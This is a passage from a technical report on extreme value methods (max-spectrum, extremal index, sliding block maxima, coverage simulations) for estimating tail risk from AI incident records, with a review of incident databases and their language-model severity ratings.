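| 2 | 4 | 8, 4, 16, 2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8, 16 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the three points has a slope of (3.5 − 1.75)/2 = 0.875, so α is about 1.14. Stoev and Michailidis recommend weighting the regression, because Y_3 averages only two maxima and is much noisier than Y_1. If we weight each scale by its number of blocks, the slope is 0.846 and α is about 1.18.

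Sixteen values are far too few for a real estimate, and the result here depends heavily on the largest one. If the largest value were 64 instead of 16, the three averages would be 2, 3 and 4.5. The unweighted slope would then be 1.25 and α would be 0.8, which implies an infinite mean instead of a finite one.

Because the method keeps the values in their original order, clustering visibly changes the plot. At small scales, a block is shorter than a typical cluster, so neighbouring blocks often take their maxima from the same shock. Doubling the block size then raises the plotted value less than it would for independent data. Once blocks are much longer than clusters, the line has the right slope but lies log₂(1/θ)/α lower than it would for independent data.

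Stoev and Michailidis illustrate this with 32,768 simulated values from the additive series above, with φ = 0.9 and α = 1.5. The max-spectrum bends upwards near scale 10, where blocks contain 1,024 values, and the line through scales 10 to 15 gives an estimate of 1.48 for α. The most widely used alternative, the Hill estimator, uses the largest values in the whole sample and ignores their order. On the same data it gives about 1.5 when calculated from the largest 200 to 400 values, but an analyst who didn't know the true α would struggle to pick that range.

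An automatic procedure can also find the bend. It starts with a few of the largest scales and adds smaller ones until the slope changes by more than chance would explain. In the example above, the good range began at scale 10, where 32,768 values give only 32 blocks. When clustering is strong, even a long record can therefore contain few blocks large enough for a reliable estimate of the tail.

Hamidieh, Stoev and Michailidis (2009), in *On the estimation of the extremal index based on scaling and resampling*, turn the gap between the two lines into an estimate of θ. Shuffling the data breaks up the clusters but keeps the same severities, so the shuffled series should behave as if θ were 1. If Y*_j is its max-spectrum, then

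θ ≈ 2^( −α(Y*_j − Y_j) ).

For daily changes in the price of crude oil, they estimate a θ of about 0.6, which means an average of somewhat under two extreme days per cluster. Their proof requires the shuffled sample to be much smaller than the square root of the record's length, so that it rarely includes two values from one cluster. A sample from 9,001 incidents would therefore have to be much smaller than about 95.

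### More blocks or longer blocks

Stoev and Michailidis prove two theorems about the error of the max-spectrum estimate, and the difference between the theorems matters a lot for short records.

Theorem 3.1 covers records in which the number of blocks and their length both grow. It assumes that values more than a fixed number of steps apart are independent, and that the maxima approach their Fréchet limit at or above a certain speed. The estimate of α then converges to the true value, and its error is approximately normal and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of blocks. The limiting variance is the same as for independent data. The proof drops the last few values of every block, which makes the remaining maxima independent. In a long block the maximum is very unlikely to be among the dropped values, so the estimate barely changes.

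Theorem 3.2 covers a fixed number of blocks that grow longer. As they do, the distribution of the estimate approaches that of the same estimate computed from a handful of independent Fréchet values. The spread of that distribution doesn't shrink, so the estimate doesn't converge to α. In this limit, the ratio of the estimate to the true α has the same distribution whatever α is, so we can simulate that distribution and use it to build a confidence interval.

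A ten-year record with yearly blocks is in the second situation. Even the best-case formula from the previous section gives a standard error of about a quarter of ξ, however many incidents each year contains. Only more blocks can reduce this error, which means waiting for more years or dividing the same years into shorter blocks. But shorter blocks bring back the problem of clusters that spill from one block into the next.

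Theorem 3.2 also assumes that the maxima of different blocks become independent as the blocks get longer. Stoev and Michailidis show in their Lemma 3.2 that this assumption nearly always holds, even for clustered data. If the rescaled maxima converge jointly to a max-stable series, the members of that series must be independent.

The argument compares two neighbouring blocks with the double block they form together. For a max-stable pair of Fréchet maxima Z₁ and Z₂,

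P(Z₁ ≤ x and Z₂ ≤ x) = exp(−V · x^(−α)),

where V is 1 if the two are always equal, 2 if they are independent, and in between otherwise. But the larger of the two is simply the maximum of the double block. Doubling a block multiplies its typical maximum by 2^(1/α), and this is the same as setting V = 2. Any lasting dependence would make double blocks grow too slowly.

The authors also could not find any ergodic heavy-tailed series with a positive θ whose block maxima stay dependent. (A series is ergodic if one long enough record reveals all of its statistical behaviour.) However, the lemma describes a limit, and at any finite block length a cluster that begins in late December can still supply the maximum for two successive years.

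### Which estimates need the extremal index

An analyst can estimate the probability of at least one catastrophic incident next year without knowing θ, because the distribution fitted to yearly maxima already includes the effect of clustering. The return level for a year is a quantile of that distribution, so it doesn't require θ either. The same is true of the worst incident of a decade, by max-stability.

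We do need θ to get from the yearly maximum to the severity of individual incidents. Since P(M_m ≤ x) is about F(x)^(θm), the chance that a single incident exceeds x is

P(severity > x) ≈ −log H(x) / (θm),

where H is the fitted curve for the maxima. Suppose that the worst of 1,000 yearly incidents has a 1% chance of exceeding x, and that extreme incidents come in clusters of five (θ = 0.2). The chance for a single incident is then about one in 20,000. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate one in 100,000 and underestimate it by a factor of five.

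Bad years are equally frequent in both versions. If one incident in 20,000 is an exceedance, a thousand incidents a year produce 0.05 exceedances a year on average, and when these come in groups of five, one year in a hundred is bad. The versions differ in how severe a bad year is, which matters to an insurer or a government that has to pay for five catastrophes at once.

Converting an expected number of incidents into a probability also requires θ. The product of exposure, frequency and severity in the first section gives the expected number of catastrophic incidents per year. If that number is small and incidents cluster, the probability of at least one in a year is only about θ times that number.

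### Sliding blocks

Calendar years are arbitrary blocks. If the two worst incidents of a decade happen in March and October of the same year, calendar-year blocks keep only the larger one, while blocks running from July to June keep both. Bücher and Segers therefore slide the block along the record one observation at a time and use the maximum from every position. A record of n values contains n − r + 1 overlapping blocks of r values, each with its own maximum.

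These maxima are strongly dependent even when the underlying incidents are not, because neighbouring windows contain nearly the same data. The authors nevertheless fit a Fréchet distribution as though the maxima were independent and then work out the true error. With k disjoint blocks' worth of data, the variance of the estimated tail index is about

- 0.608α²/k for disjoint blocks
- 0.495α²/k for sliding blocks.

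Bücher and Segers find the same reduction of more than 18% whatever the serial dependence of the series. This is about as useful as having 23% more blocks, so ten years of data would be worth a little over twelve. For return levels at α = 1, the variance falls by 11% for the 50-block level and 15% for the 10,000-block level. Sliding blocks also make the estimate less sensitive to block length, which is useful when nobody knows the right one. For independent data, the bias is the same as with disjoint blocks.

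Bücher and Segers tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from 1967 to 2016. They considered it unrealistic to treat all fifty years as one stationary series, so they fitted ten years at a time, using blocks of 62 trading days, and checked whether the next quarter's worst day exceeded the estimated return level. Over 160 quarters, the worst day should have exceeded the 20-, 40- and 80-quarter levels about 8, 4 and 2 times. For losses, the counts were 10, 7 and 1. If the quarters were independent, seven or more exceedances would happen by chance about one time in nine when four were expected, so the result is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about levels far beyond the data.

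A common way to get confidence intervals for this method is the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many resampled versions of the data. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (2024) shows that resampling the sliding maxima directly is inconsistent, meaning that it gets the uncertainty wrong even with unlimited data. Resampling the paper's "circular block maxima" instead solves the problem.

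### Likelihood and Bayesian theory for clustered records

Carl and colleagues extend the theory of the full GEV fit to clustered series. They assume that dependence fades with time, and in their proof they leave a short gap between blocks so that the maxima are nearly independent. The maximum likelihood estimates then have approximately the same normal distribution as for independent data, with a variance that depends on ξ and the number of blocks but not on θ. Clustering affects only the bias, because it makes each block effectively shorter.

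Carl and colleagues also prove the first results of this kind for Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a prior distribution over the parameters to give a posterior distribution. In large samples, if the bias is negligible, a 95% credible interval for ξ, or for a return level, contains the true value about 95% of the time. This holds despite three good reasons to distrust the posterior: the GEV curve is only an approximation, the calculation treats dependent maxima as independent, and the recommended priors for location and scale use the data.

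The extremal index is an exception. To estimate it, they transform each block maximum into

Y = −m · log F(M_m).

Let Y = −m log F(M_m). If P(M_m ≤ x) = F(x)^(θm), then P(Y > y) = e^(−θy), so Y has an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ, and one over the average Y estimates θ. In practice F is unknown, so the analyst replaces F(M_m) with the share of all recorded values that are no larger than M_m.

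That replacement gives the naive posterior's intervals the wrong width. The naive posterior treats the k values of Y as independent exponential draws, which gives a variance of θ²/k. But the Y's all rely on the same estimated F, which comes from the same data as the maxima, so the true variance of the estimate is θ⁴σ²(θ)/k, where σ²(θ) depends on how the series clusters. A longer record doesn't correct the error, because both variances shrink at the same rate. For example, if the estimate's standard deviation were 1.5 times what the posterior implied, a 95% interval would contain the true θ only about 81% of the time. Carl and colleagues correct this by estimating σ²(θ) and rescaling the posterior around the best estimate so that its variance matches.

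When we estimate very high quantiles for single events, the correction for θ matters little compared with error in ξ. An error in θ changes such a quantile by a roughly fixed factor, which is about 1.4 if θ is wrong by a factor of two and ξ is 0.5. The effect of an error in ξ keeps growing as we extrapolate further, and eventually becomes much larger.

The intervals are still wide with a moderate number of blocks, as their example shows. They took 5,217 daily returns of the MSCI World share index, from 2000 to 2024, and chose to divide them into 50 blocks of 104 trading days, or about half a year each. The 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.08 to 0.59, which corresponds to an α between 1.7 and 12.5. The average cluster contains between 2.2 and 3.8 extreme losses. They estimate that the market loses more than about 6% on one day in a thousand, with an interval from about 5% to 10.5%. The theorems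 only describe what happens as the number of blocks grows, so simulation is needed to test how well such intervals perform in much shorter records.

### Assumptions that can fail

All of these results require a stationary series. A trend in the scale of the harms can inflate the estimate of ξ. For example, if ξ is 0.5 throughout but the scale grows exponentially to ten times its original value over the record, the logged maxima will vary more than the tail alone would make them. An analyst who attributes all of their variance to the tail will estimate a ξ of about 0.72, or an α of 1.4 instead of 2.

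Clustering can also change over time. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) replaces the single θ with a function that in effect gives each moment its own extremal index. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025) estimates θ for daily rainfall using a threshold that varies with whatever drives the extremes. This works if we can measure the driver. For AI incidents, we would have to know which measurable quantity, if any, the severity of harm follows.

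The assumption that dependence fades over time fails when all incidents share a permanent cause. For example, nearly every AI system might inherit the same weakness from a common design, and that weakness might multiply the severity of every incident by the same unknown factor. Incidents twenty years apart would then still be dependent. The whole record would contain only one draw of that factor, even if the series were stationary and a curve fit its maxima well. The record would therefore provide no evidence about how much larger the factor could have been, or could become if developers replaced the design.

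Finally, θ has to be greater than zero. Hamidieh and colleagues call a θ of zero pathological, and it doesn't arise in most standard models. But it can occur when dependence lasts a very long time. *Extremal clustering under moderate long range dependence and moderately heavy tails* (2020) studies series of this kind, in which clusters of extremes grow without limit.

θ can also be zero if cluster sizes have such a heavy tail that their mean is infinite. Suppose cluster sizes have a tail index κ below 1 and all incidents within a cluster are about equally severe. The number of clusters among n incidents then grows only as n^κ, so the typical maximum grows as n^(κ/α) instead of n^(1/α). With κ = 0.5 and a true α of 1, the max-spectrum would have a slope of 0.5, and an analyst would report an α of 2. Unlike the trend in the previous example, this clustering makes the tail look lighter than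 it is.

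## What simulations show about short and clustered records

Statisticians test how the methods in the previous section perform on records of realistic length by simulation. They generate many artificial records from a process whose tail they know, compute an interval from each, and calculate the share of intervals that contain the true value. This share is called coverage. A 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%. If coverage is much lower, an analyst who trusts the interval will be wrong much more often than the 5% of the time they expect.

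### Blocks that are too short for the clusters

Stoev and Michailidis tested the max-spectrum on simulated series in which each value is the larger of a new shock and φ times the previous value. They set the true α to 1.5 and generated 1,000 series of 32,768 values for each of five values of φ. They then fitted the line to block lengths at or above a chosen minimum and built confidence intervals from the normal approximation in their Theorem 3.1.

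With φ = 0.9, the extremal index is θ = 1 − 0.9^1.5, or about 0.15, so the average cluster has about seven extreme values. When the smallest block held 32 values, the 95% intervals contained the true α in only 12.3% of the series. Coverage rose to 73.8% with 64 values, 91.1% with 128 and 94.1% with 256. Weaker clustering allowed shorter blocks:

| φ | θ | Average cluster size | Shortest block tested with at least 94% coverage | Full blocks of that length in 1,498 incidents |
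|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 8 | 187 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 16 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 32 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 64 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 6.8 | 256 | 5 |

Blocks of 32 fail even though clusters have only about seven members, because the average base-2 logarithm of the maximum of m values grows with log₂[1 + (m − 1)θ]/α in this process, not with log₂(m)/α. Going from 32 to 64 values raises it by 0.88/α instead of 1/α, so an analyst who used only those two block sizes would estimate α at about 1.70. Using 256 and 512 values would give 1.52. The error at short blocks isn't huge, but 32,768 values contain 1,024 blocks of 32, so the interval is narrow enough to miss the true α. The error is also dangerous, because an α that is too high makes catastrophes look rarer than they are.

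Choosing the block length automatically doesn't solve this. For φ = 0.9, the paper's procedure picked blocks of 32 in more than 70% of the series, while blocks of 64 gave the smallest mean squared error. Both lengths are sensible for a point estimate, but the standard interval based on the automatic choice would have missed the true value most of the time.

The last column of the table applies these results to the 1,498 rated AI incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed. If AI incidents cluster as strongly as the φ = 0.9 series, the record contains only five full blocks that are long enough. Even the 9,001 incidents in the merged databases would give only 35. If the clusters are much smaller, there are more usable blocks, but the analyst has to estimate the cluster size from the same short record.

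### Correct coverage with four blocks

Very long blocks leave too few maxima for the normal approximation to work well. With blocks of 2,048 values, only 16 maxima remain at the smallest scale, and coverage falls to about 90% for every φ.

Stoev and Michailidis therefore built a second kind of interval from their Theorem 3.2, which applies to a fixed number of blocks. They simulated the distribution of the estimate from 1,000 random sets of independent Fréchet values (a Monte Carlo method) and used it, rather than a formula, to turn each estimate into an interval. With just four blocks of 8,192 values, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.3% and 95.9% of the time, depending on φ.

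The intervals have the right coverage because they are as wide as four maxima require. If we assume independent Fréchet maxima and weight each scale by its number of blocks, the upper end of a 95% interval for α is roughly ten times the lower end. An estimate of 1.5 would have an interval from about 0.35 to 3.7. At the lower end, an incident 100 times larger is only 5 times rarer, and at the upper end about 25 million times rarer.

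A 95% interval can contain the true value 95% of the time and still be too wide to inform any decision. Five blocks of 256 incidents would do little better than four, because the max-spectrum would have five maxima at the first scale, two at the next and one at the last.

The Monte Carlo method doesn't solve the problem with short blocks either. With φ = 0.9 and blocks of 32, its coverage was 16.3%. It accounts for having few maxima but not for the bias that arises when clusters are too large for the blocks.

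### Likelihood and Bayesian intervals from twelve blocks

Carl and colleagues tested the full GEV fit on much shorter records, with 360, 1,800, 3,600 and 10,800 values. The shortest record gave 12 blocks of 30 values. For a heavy-tailed process with ξ = 1 and clusters of two on average, the 95% intervals for ξ from 12 blocks contained the true value 90% to 92% of the time, which is surprisingly close to the intended 95%.

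This process is an easy test, however, because its individual values already follow a Fréchet distribution, so its maxima have the right shape at any block length. The simulations also included an ARCH model, a standard description of share prices that alternate between calm and turbulent periods, with ξ at about 0.21 or 0.49. Its maxima only approach a GEV distribution as blocks get longer, and the intervals for ξ reached good coverage only with 1,800 values or more, slightly more than the number of rated AI incidents.

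The intervals from 12 blocks are also wide. At ξ = 1, the theoretical standard error of the full fit is about 1.23/√k for k blocks, or 0.36 with 12. A typical 95% interval for ξ would run from about 0.3 to 1.7, or an α between 0.6 and 3.3.

For return levels, the shape of the interval also matters. The return level estimated here was the value that the maximum has a 10% chance of exceeding over a future period as long as the whole record. In the heavy-tailed process with 12 blocks, symmetric intervals from maximum likelihood had 79% coverage, while asymmetric intervals had 92%. The asymmetric intervals came from drawing many plausible sets of parameters, calculating the return level for each and taking the middle 95% of the results. This lets the interval extend much further upwards than downwards, as it should when the tail is heavy.

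Bayesian estimates were far more stable than maximum likelihood estimates in the smallest samples. With 12 blocks, the mean squared error of the Bayesian estimate of ξ was 42% of the maximum likelihood figure. For the return level, the ratio rounded to 0.00, so the maximum likelihood error was at least 200 times larger. Presumably a few samples gave very high estimates of ξ, which led to implausibly large return levels when extrapolated. The prior distribution makes such values of ξ less likely. With 360 blocks, the two methods had nearly the same error for ξ, so the advantage at 12 blocks came largely from the prior. A prior is a legitimate way to use outside knowledge, but there is little agreement about what it should be for AI harms.

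Using more blocks did not always improve coverage. The next table shows the coverage of symmetric 95% Bayesian intervals for another of the paper's models, which has a light tail (ξ = 0) and clusters of about 2.5 values. Each row divides the same 10,800 values into a different number of blocks.

| Number of blocks | Values per block | Coverage for ξ | Coverage for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 360 | 94% | 92% |
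| 60 | 180 | 95% | 90% |
| 120 | 90 | 95% | 81% |
| 360 | 30 | 81% | 8% |

With 120 blocks, the interval for the tail index ξ still works, but the interval for the extremal index θ already misses the true value about one time in five. Estimates that depend on θ may therefore need longer blocks than estimates of ξ do. In the smallest records, coverage for θ in this model was only 74% with 12 blocks of 30, and cutting the same 360 values into 51 blocks of 7 lowered it to 6%.

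### Bootstrap intervals and sliding blocks

Bücher and Staud explain in *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* why the obvious bootstrap gets the uncertainty of sliding-block estimates wrong. It cuts the series of sliding maxima into segments, draws segments at random with replacement, and refits the curve to each new sample. But the last windows of one segment share observations with the first windows of the next. Random drawing separates them, which removes part of the correlation between the maxima, so the bootstrap underestimates the variance.

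Their repair changes how the maxima are formed:

1. Cut the original record into segments that are each two or three blocks long.
2. Join the end of each segment to its own beginning, so that it forms a circle.
3. Slide the window around each circle and record the maximum at every position.
4. Draw whole circles at random with replacement and refit the curve, many times over.

No window now crosses from one segment to another, so the circles are nearly independent, and every observation falls in the same number of windows. A few windows combine values from the two ends of a segment, which were not neighbours in the original record, but this added almost no bias in the simulations.

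Bücher and Staud tested the method on records of 50 to 100 blocks with 365 values each, with ξ between −0.2 and 0.2 and clusters of one or two values on average. In each setting, they estimated the 100-block return level for each of 1,000 simulated records, with 1,000 bootstrap samples per record. Even the theoretically correct bootstraps mostly had coverage below 95%, especially with fewer blocks. Squared bias typically made up 1.4% of the estimates' mean squared error and never more than 12%. Variance accounted for the rest, so the main problem was a shortage of blocks.

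They then worked out how much wider the intervals had to be to reach 95%, and fitted a rule to the results:

enlargement factor ≈ 2.48 − 0.01 × (number of blocks) + 0.68ξ.

With 50 blocks and ξ = 0.2, the bootstrap interval has to be made about 2.1 times as wide. With 100 blocks the factor is 1.6. The corrected intervals had nearly the right coverage, and intervals from sliding blocks were narrower than those from disjoint blocks. The rule also worked on simulated share returns with an estimated ξ of 0.22, using 20 to 80 yearly blocks.

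The paper warns against applying the correction outside 40 to 100 blocks, to other return levels, or to a ξ beyond ±0.2. A record of AI incidents that begins in 2016 has about ten yearly blocks, and an α of 2 would mean a ξ of 0.5. There is no tested correction for that case. Uncorrected intervals would probably be much too narrow, since the necessary enlargement grew as blocks became fewer and tails heavier.

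### Checking the block length on a short record

An analyst could try to detect blocks that are too short with the max-stability test from Belzile and Davison. They simulated 25, 50 or 100 groups of 2, 5 or 10 values, with 2,000 repetitions. The smallest design needs 50 blocks, in 25 pairs. Dividing 1,498 incidents into 50 equal blocks allows at most 29 per block, which is shorter than the blocks of 32 that failed badly when φ was 0.9. Five blocks of 256 would provide only two pairs to compare.

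False alarms were a minor problem for the simplest version of the test. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject an adequate block length 5% of the time. With 25 pairs of maxima, each taken from 30 values of a light-tailed Weibull distribution, the one-parameter version wrongly rejected it 6.9% of the time and the three-parameter version 9.6%. For maxima of normal values, the three-parameter version's false alarm rate reached 12% in one of the larger designs.

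Belzile and Davison also simulated clustered series with ξ between 0 and 0.4. The test became better at detecting clustering as the clusters grew, and the value of ξ made no difference. Once the blocks were long compared with the clusters, the test rarely rejected, which is correct because the remaining error was small. But with only a handful of blocks, an analyst can't tell whether a failure to reject means that the error is small or that the test had too little data.

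### Simulated records and real ones

All four studies used some version of the process in which a shock fades by a constant proportion at each step. Real clusters may grow before they fade, or stop abruptly when someone fixes the cause, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent designs would be.

The choice of severity distribution matters even more. The lognormal in the earlier example has a true limit of ξ = 0 but an apparent ξ of 0.62 with 100 incidents per block. With 50 such blocks, the standard error is about 0.15, so a 95% interval would almost never contain zero. In a simulation based on this distribution, coverage would therefore be near 0% for the same method that exceeds 90% on Fréchet data. High coverage in a published simulation is reassuring only if real severities resemble the simulated ones.

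With real data, nobody knows the true tail, so methods can disagree with no way to settle which is right. *Estimating heavy-tail exponents through max self-similarity* analyses 2,167 fire insurance losses in Denmark from 1980 to 1990, a record not much longer than that of rated AI incidents. The max-spectrum gives an α of 1.66, while the Hill estimator gives 1.39 when calculated from the largest 1,000 losses. A loss 100 times larger is about 2,100 times rarer under the first estimate and about 600 times rarer under the second. These losses are all measured in money and come from a single kind of accident, so they are much easier to compare with one another than AI incidents are.

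The simulations also assume that the process and the way it is recorded stay the same. *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (2025) relaxes part of this assumption by deleting observations at random from 50 blocks of 90 values, with 10,000 repetitions per setting. Random gaps have little effect on the tail index if the share of missing values stays constant. Losing half the values has the same effect as halving the block length, which at ξ = 0.5 lowers the scale of the maxima by about 30% without changing ξ. But if a database captured 10% of incidents in its first year and nearly all of them in its last, the typical recorded maximum at ξ = 0.5 would roughly triple over the period even if the underlying process had not changed. In a stationary fit, part of that growth would appear as a heavier tail.

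## What the AI incident databases record and how they rate severity

Every method described so far needs a list of incidents with a number for the size of each. The AI incident databases record thousands of events, but they mostly describe harm in words, categories or ratings.

### Who collects incidents and what counts as one

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts, and its editors turn them into incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event or episode, and any number of reports can belong to it, so a later lawsuit or regulator's response doesn't create a second incident. An event doesn't qualify if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors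 record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

In September 2026, recent entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database included one about an AI note-taker that reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record, and one about a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Both incidents caused harm, but there is no obvious way to measure its severity as a number.

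The second database, AIAAIC (for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), also relies on people to curate each entry. The third, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, groups news reports into events. It includes hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds ratings to the incidents in the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

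| Database | How incidents get in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public and expert submissions, reviewed by editors | Incident numbers up to 1,697 in September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Curated entries | 2,872 incidents together with the AI Incident Database, after merging |
| OECD monitor | Groups of news reports | 6,129 further incidents, after removing hazards and duplicates |
| MIT tracker | Copies from the AI Incident Database | 1,600 |

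The figure of 1,697 is the latest identifier and slightly overstates the number of incidents, because editors retire the identifiers of duplicates.

The two merged totals come from Allmendinger and colleagues, who used a language model to combine the records. The model first removed OECD events without actual harm. It then compared records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other to identify those describing the same incident. It was instructed to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

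That rule is sensible for counting incidents, but in extreme value analysis, two records of one severe incident look like a cluster of two extreme events, which lowers the estimated extremal index. The AI Incident Database's editors may also deliberately keep one incident for a whole campaign, such as a series of scams, alongside separate incidents for individual cases within it. An analyst who adds up the losses would count those cases twice.

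### How a language model rates severity

The MIT tracker is the only one of these four sources built around severity ratings. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the original version produced them, using two requests to a language model for each incident:

1. The model reads the reports, summarises the incident, lists the harms in each category and classifies the type of risk.
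2. In a separate request, the model sees only the structured list of harms and rates the severity of each.

The second request leaves out the commentary in the original reports because Mylius found that it contributed to errors. The model also writes a short justification for every decision, so readers can check why an incident received its rating.

Mylius took the original ten categories of harm, which include physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker now has 13 categories. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Mylius doesn't treat severity levels as equivalent across categories, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm needn't be equally bad.

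Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's in about 20% of incidents, and much further off in a few. Errors were more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in those that involve quantities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting article. Another of its pages, *How is AI harming us?*, says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. That level of agreement would also be less reassuring if the experts often disagree with each other.

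Giudici and colleagues analysed the June 2026 version of the data, which has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories for each of 1,498 incidents, or 44,940 ratings in all. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5.

It is tempting to read these figures as 1,166 small losses and ten enormous ones, but both halves of that reading are doubtful. The lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so many of the 1,166 may involve no financial loss at all. The meaning of a 5 is also unclear. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, used a five-level scale in a survey of experts and based it on work by CSET and Mylius. It gives these definitions for two of the categories:

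| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

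If the tracker used the same definitions, its ten worst incidents would have cost at least a trillion dollars between them, which is not credible. Either the tracker has different cut-offs for financial harm or the ratings are wrong. (The survey's scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.)

Even if the ratings were correct, they wouldn't show which incidents pass California's legal thresholds for a catastrophe. The 50-death threshold falls in the middle of level 3, and the $1 billion threshold falls in the middle of level 4. Level 4 for physical harm is also very broad. The tracker assigns it to a 2018 airliner accident, and an event with half a million deaths would also be level 4 on the survey's scale.

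### Why ratings have no tail index

A GEV curve fitted to severity ratings would mean very little, even though the ratings are numbers and software can easily fit one.

The severity scale stops at 5, so a record-breaking catastrophe would get the same rating as the ten incidents already rated 5. With ten such incidents among 1,498, a block of 150 incidents has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a block of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance. As blocks get longer, every maximum becomes a 5, but the block-maxima method estimates the tail from how widely the maxima vary.

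Extending the scale upwards wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that ratings only give an order. Suppose severity X has a power-law tail with index α, and someone relabels the scale so that every value is squared. The order of incidents stays the same, but

P(X² > x) = P(X > √x) ≈ C · x^(−α/2),

so the tail index is now α/2. Taking logarithms also preserves the order, and it turns a pure power law into an exponential distribution, which has ξ = 0 and no tail index. If all we know is which incidents are worse than others, the data are compatible with heavy and light tails alike.

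The financial ratings show how much this matters. Of the 1,498 incidents, 332 had a rating other than 1. Suppose all of them had a rating of 2 or higher (some may in fact have a 0, which the data also allow). Ten of the 332 reached level 5, so reaching level 5 is about 33 times rarer than reaching level 2. To turn this into a tail index, we have to decide how much larger each level is than the one below. If the ratio is s, level 5 is s³ times larger than level 2, and

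α = log 33.2 / (3 log s).

| Ratio between neighbouring levels | Implied tail index α | An event 100 times larger is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.51 | about 10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | about 3 |

All three rows use the same ratings, but the choice of ratio determines whether the mean severity is finite. Errors in the ratings have a modest effect by comparison. If only five of the ten ratings of 5 were correct, α in the middle row would rise from 0.51 to 0.61.

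If the tracker published cut-offs in dollars and applied them consistently, the labels would be unambiguous, and an analyst could treat the ratings as bands and fit a power law to the number of incidents in each. But with bands as wide as those in the survey, an error of one level can misstate the loss by a factor of 100, and an error of two levels by a factor of 10,000. The top band would also still have no upper limit, so the data would not show how the tail behaves within it.

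Ratings are useful for questions that depend only on the order of the levels. Giudici and colleagues calculated a score for how strongly each category's ratings concentrate towards the upper end of the scale. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest (0.359) and environmental damage lowest (0.250). For inferred harm, which the rater deduces from other information about the incident, financial loss scored highest (0.368). An analyst can also estimate how often incidents reach level 4 or 5, as long as the conclusion doesn't extend beyond the scale.

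### Deaths, money and people affected

Extrapolating beyond the largest recorded incident requires measuring severity in natural units. CSET distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or property damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination, and notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy. But few fields in these databases record the amount of either kind of harm.

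An early set of annotations, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, covers about 100 incidents. It records deaths only as true or false, and 8 incidents are marked true. "False" means only that the annotators found no evidence of a death. Annotators were to enter a financial cost if a source reported one. The severity labels are also hard to use because they treat near misses like actual harm. An incident can be "severe" if a few people were killed or almost killed. Annotators concluded that harm had occurred in 41 incidents, marked 15 as near misses, and couldn't tell for another 44.

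The next version of the annotations used a stricter definition of AI harm, which requires an identifiable victim and a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 268 labels for the sector in which incidents occurred, but only 174 of these remain under the stricter definition, so the choice of definition determines whether about a third of this small record is counted.

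The merged dataset is much larger, but its codebook covers only which types of harm occurred, not how much. An analyst could use it to count fatal incidents but not the deaths in each one. The MIT data have fields for the number of people involved. Giudici and colleagues mention these fields but don't use them in their analysis or report how often they contain a number.

Without such fields, an analyst has to extract numbers from the reports themselves. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to do this for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching incidents in 2024, with one case of harm in each. For 2025, they found 12 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

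Six of those 12 incidents concerned individual people, so nearly the whole total came from the other six. Three of these were safety tests and three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. An analyst looking for the largest incident of 2025 by number of people would select one of these six, although none describes a single event. That maximum would also be uncertain by a factor of about eleven.

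Financial losses can also be hard to record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a scam that cost $25.6 million, which is a clear loss to an identifiable victim. The loss from Facebook's face recognition system is harder to record, because the $650 million privacy settlement that Meta, its owner, agreed to in Illinois doesn't measure what users lost.

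Random errors in recorded severity do not change the tail index in the long run if they multiply each true severity by an independent random factor with a lighter tail. In a short record, however, one wrong maximum can change the estimate a lot, as in the 16-value example of the max-spectrum.

### News reports as a measure of severity

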